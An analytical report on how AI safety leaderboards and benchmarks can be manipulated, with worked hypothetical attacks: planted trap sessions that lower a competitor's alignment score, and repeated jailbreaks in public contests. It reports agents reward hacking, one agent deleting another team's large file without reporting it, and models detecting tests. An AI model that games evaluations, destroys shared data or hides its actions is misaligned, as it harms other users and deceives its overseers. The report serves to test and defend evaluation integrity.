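Fake users could more easily influence the three of the original five measures that depend on what the user clicks or writes: approval of the finished task, praise or complaints, and whether the user accepts the agent's corrections. The other two come from the agent's technical record, which shows how quickly it recovers from a failed command and whether it calls a tool that does not exist. Judging alignment failures requires both the record of what the agent did and the user's instructions, which determine whether it had permission.

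With 90,000 sessions, a language model almost certainly has to do most of the judging. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used one to judge about 8,600 real transcripts, with a rubric for each kind of misbehaviour. Each rubric set out how to decide whether the misbehaviour had occurred, whether that decision was a close call and whether the case was severe.

Language models used as judges can also be biased. In September, Arena reported that language models prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. That result concerned choices between answers, but a judge might also be lenient about failures by models from its own developer, which could change the ranking even without an attacker.

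### A hypothetical attack with planted sessions

Suppose the sessions are divided equally among the 27 models, about 3,333 each, and 3% of sessions contain a failure. The 3% is only illustrative. For comparison, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misbehaviour in about 2% of its sessions.

An attacker who wants to harm a competitor could add sessions in which the competitor's model fails. Raising a failure rate from p to τ among n sessions takes

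k = n(τ − p)/(1 − τ)

planted failures. To go from 3% to 4%, the attacker needs 3,333 × 0.01/0.96, or about 35. With 34, the rate would be 134/3,367, which also rounds to 4%. The margin of error from honest sessions is about ±0.6 percentage points, so readers would probably take the increase for a real difference.

Random assignment makes a targeted attack harder. If each of 27 models is equally likely to be assigned, an attacker needs about 940 sessions to get the target model 35 times, and the target would have to fail every time. The attacker cannot write the agent's side of the conversation, so they have to set a trap, such as asking the agent to free space on a disk that also holds someone else's files.

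A trap can change the ranking only if it catches some models more often than others, because otherwise it raises every model's failure rate equally. If a trap catches the target half the time and the other models one time in ten, about 2,300 sessions would raise the target's failure rate by one percentage point more than the others'. The attacker would not need to recognise the target, because they could use the same trap in every session.

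As with honest votes on chosen questions, a check for false reports would miss these failures, because each one would be real.

Making one's own model look safer takes much more work. To lower its failure rate from 3% to 2%, an attacker needs 1,667 extra sessions without a failure, and would have to run about 45,000 sessions to be assigned the model that often.

Agent Mode is free for users, so Arena would pay for much of the attack. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) gives a median cost of $33.11 per coding task for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a cent or two for the cheapest models. Arena therefore has a financial reason to limit heavy users, whether or not it suspects them of cheating.

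Arena's June description of its method does not mention a filter for planted sessions. Arena removes anomalous votes from its voting leaderboards and may screen agent sessions in a similar way. Several measures would make the attack harder:

- **Random sampling.** Agent Mode had 128,244 sessions in one week around June. If Arena drew 90,000 at random from four such weeks, it would include only about 18% of the planted sessions, so the attacker would need nearly six times as many.
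- **One session per account.** The attack with the trap would then need about 2,300 accounts, and Arena could look for connections between them.
- **Replaying tasks.** Arena could give a suspicious task to all 27 models and count it only as often as unrelated users bring similar ones.

More data would also make the Alignment Index harder to manipulate. By 22 November, the Coding Index used 1,064,228 sessions for 69 models, or about 15,400 per model. If the Alignment Index had as many per model, raising a model's failure rate from 3% to 4% would take about 160 planted failures. The attacker would need about 11,000 sessions to plant them, even if the target failed every time.

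Tallies of public complaints are easier to distort. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the website Reward Hacking in the Wild lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, collected from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. Software rated 121 of them severe, so 12 believable false reports could increase that number by about 10%. The website counts the reports by type and severity, and warns that they are not verified events. Ranking models by these counts would also penalise the models with the most users.

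### Tests that the publisher runs

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Its researchers write the tests, run new models on them and keep the questions private to keep them out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent earns a good score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

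OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Fake accounts cannot change these figures, because outsiders do not take part in the runs, but the ranking does depend on Gray Swan's choice of scenarios. Each score is the average of 25 scenarios, so a single scenario can change it by up to 4 percentage points, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Replacing one scenario could change the order near the top, but it could not explain the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

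Private questions can also leak. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could record them. Testers can reduce this risk by using accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

AILuminate, which MLCommons first released in December 2024, has the same weakness. It tests models with about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to privacy. Language models judge the answers, and each tested model gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Developers can prepare with a separate set of practice prompts, but keeping the test prompts hidden makes it harder to get a good grade by memorising answers.

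Public tests require less trust in the tester but are easier to train for. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common techniques for getting around refusals. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

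Arena combined real users' requests with controlled tests. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports that Arena chose 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to each of 15 open-weight models in an offline environment. Other models judged the results. The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five attempts, so the reported rate depends heavily on whether the publisher counts individual runs or requests that succeeded at least once.

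Planted conversations could influence which requests Arena chooses, but Arena tests every model on the same ones. Suppose a company planted 50 of the 735 requests, and its own model refuses all 50 while a competitor's model complies with them all. If both models comply with 15% of the other requests, the company's model would score 14% and the competitor's 21%. Getting 50 requests chosen would be difficult, though, because the attacker would not know which ones Arena would pick, and Arena could remove near-copies.

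### Contests as rankings

Gray Swan's contests are open to the public, so they are more exposed to fake accounts than its private tests. The contest site is called Arena but is separate from the leaderboard company of the same name. Participants try to make unnamed models break a rule, and Gray Swan ranks the models by the share of attempts that succeed.

The contest of 16 to 27 November drew 4,508 people, who made 5.7 million attempts to break models and succeeded 157,308 times. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Only 1,179 participants broke any model, averaging 133 successes each, so a fairly small group largely determined the ranking. A low success rate may mean that a model is robust, or that the best attackers spent their time on other models.

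Each of the 26 tested models received about 220,000 attempts on average. If every repeated success counts, a person with one working attack could raise a model's attack success rate from 0.3% to 1% by using it about 1,550 times. Someone could also lower a model's rate by sending harmless messages, but halving it would take another 220,000 messages. Hiding the models' names makes both tactics harder. Counting each distinct attack only once would prevent repeats from raising the rate.

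A contest is more reliable for finding weaknesses than for ranking models. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, no matter how many accounts the attacker has. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reported a 100% attack success rate in tests of 50 agents from 10 AI companies. Participants caused 60,000 policy violations, about one in every 25 chats.

Gray Swan also uses attacks from the contests in its own tests, which gives outsiders some indirect influence on the tracker. Employees of an AI company could submit attacks that work on competitors' models and withhold those that work on their own. This tactic has limits because other contestants submit attacks too, and Zou found that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

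### Expert grades

The Future of Life Institute chooses the reviewers for its AI Safety Index and publishes their names, so fake accounts can't be used to influence the grades. The reviewers grade companies instead of individual models, using public documents, the companies' questionnaire answers and results from outside benchmarks. No company received an overall grade above C+ in the 2025 editions.

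A company can still improve its grade by publishing a good safety policy, whether or not its staff follow it. Readers who disagree with a grade can examine most of the same evidence. But if false data distort a benchmark that the reviewers use, their grades may reflect the error.

### When real use and controlled tests disagree

Grok 4.7 was among the highest-scoring models on the Alignment Index in October, but it cheated in 50.9% of runs in Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, the second-worst result among 20 models. Both results could be right, because the index covers several kinds of failure in everyday work, while Gray Swan's scenarios probably give agents more chances to cheat than most users' tasks do.

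Arena argued in its October funding announcement that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses models' ability to detect tests, and its approach combines fixed tests with monitoring of models in training and use. Sessions with real users avoid much of this problem because the model is doing ordinary work. Users also bring tasks that a tester would not think of.

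But records of real use do not necessarily compare models fairly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that its data cannot reliably compare models. People may choose different models for different jobs, so a model that gets riskier work could seem less safe. Arena avoids this problem by assigning models at random, but this means accepting sessions from strangers.

Controlled tests give every model the same tasks and can cover dangers that rarely come up in ordinary use, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. They also keep out fake voters. But readers have to trust that the tester chose fair scenarios, judged the results consistently and published the bad ones along with the good.

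### Evaluators with customers to please

Some of the companies Arena ranks are also its paying customers, and they can test unreleased models with the same users who provide data for the public rankings, according to Sacra, an investment research company. Arena could lose these customers if it ranks their models low, though this does not prove favouritism. A paying developer might also learn how to score well before its competitors do, as with private variants on the voting leaderboards.

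TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among Arena's backers. None of the three is among the investors named in the October funding round, so the article may be referring to other support. Arena's founders respond that neutrality is built into their method. In its October announcement, Arena also presented itself as the neutral third party the world needs to check whether AI is safe in use.

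Random assignment and a single formula for all models make it harder to favour a customer when calculating scores. But they do not constrain earlier decisions, such as which failures count or which model judges the sessions.

Gray Swan has similar ties. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI developers findings they can cite in a model card, the document a developer publishes about a model. Its *Research-First AI Security* advertises software that protects models in use, so the company could benefit if unprotected models do badly in its tests. On 2 December, Gray Swan added results to the tracker for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which suggests that this version includes the company's protection. Nemotron had been the easiest model to break in the November contest. Gray Swan has an independence policy and invites reports of errors,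 but outsiders cannot check the private questions.

The nonprofits that publish rankings have interests too. MLCommons has AI companies among its members. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so critics may suspect it of wanting companies to get low grades, although outside experts assign the grades.

A developer can also influence evaluators without paying them, by choosing who gets access to its unreleased models. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

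Even so, an evaluator with paying customers may be better than developers testing their own models, which is where most public safety data come from, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Evaluators could reduce the remaining conflict of interest by publishing how much each ranked company pays them. They could also let a second organisation rerun a random sample of the hidden tests under a confidentiality agreement, to check the results without releasing the questions.
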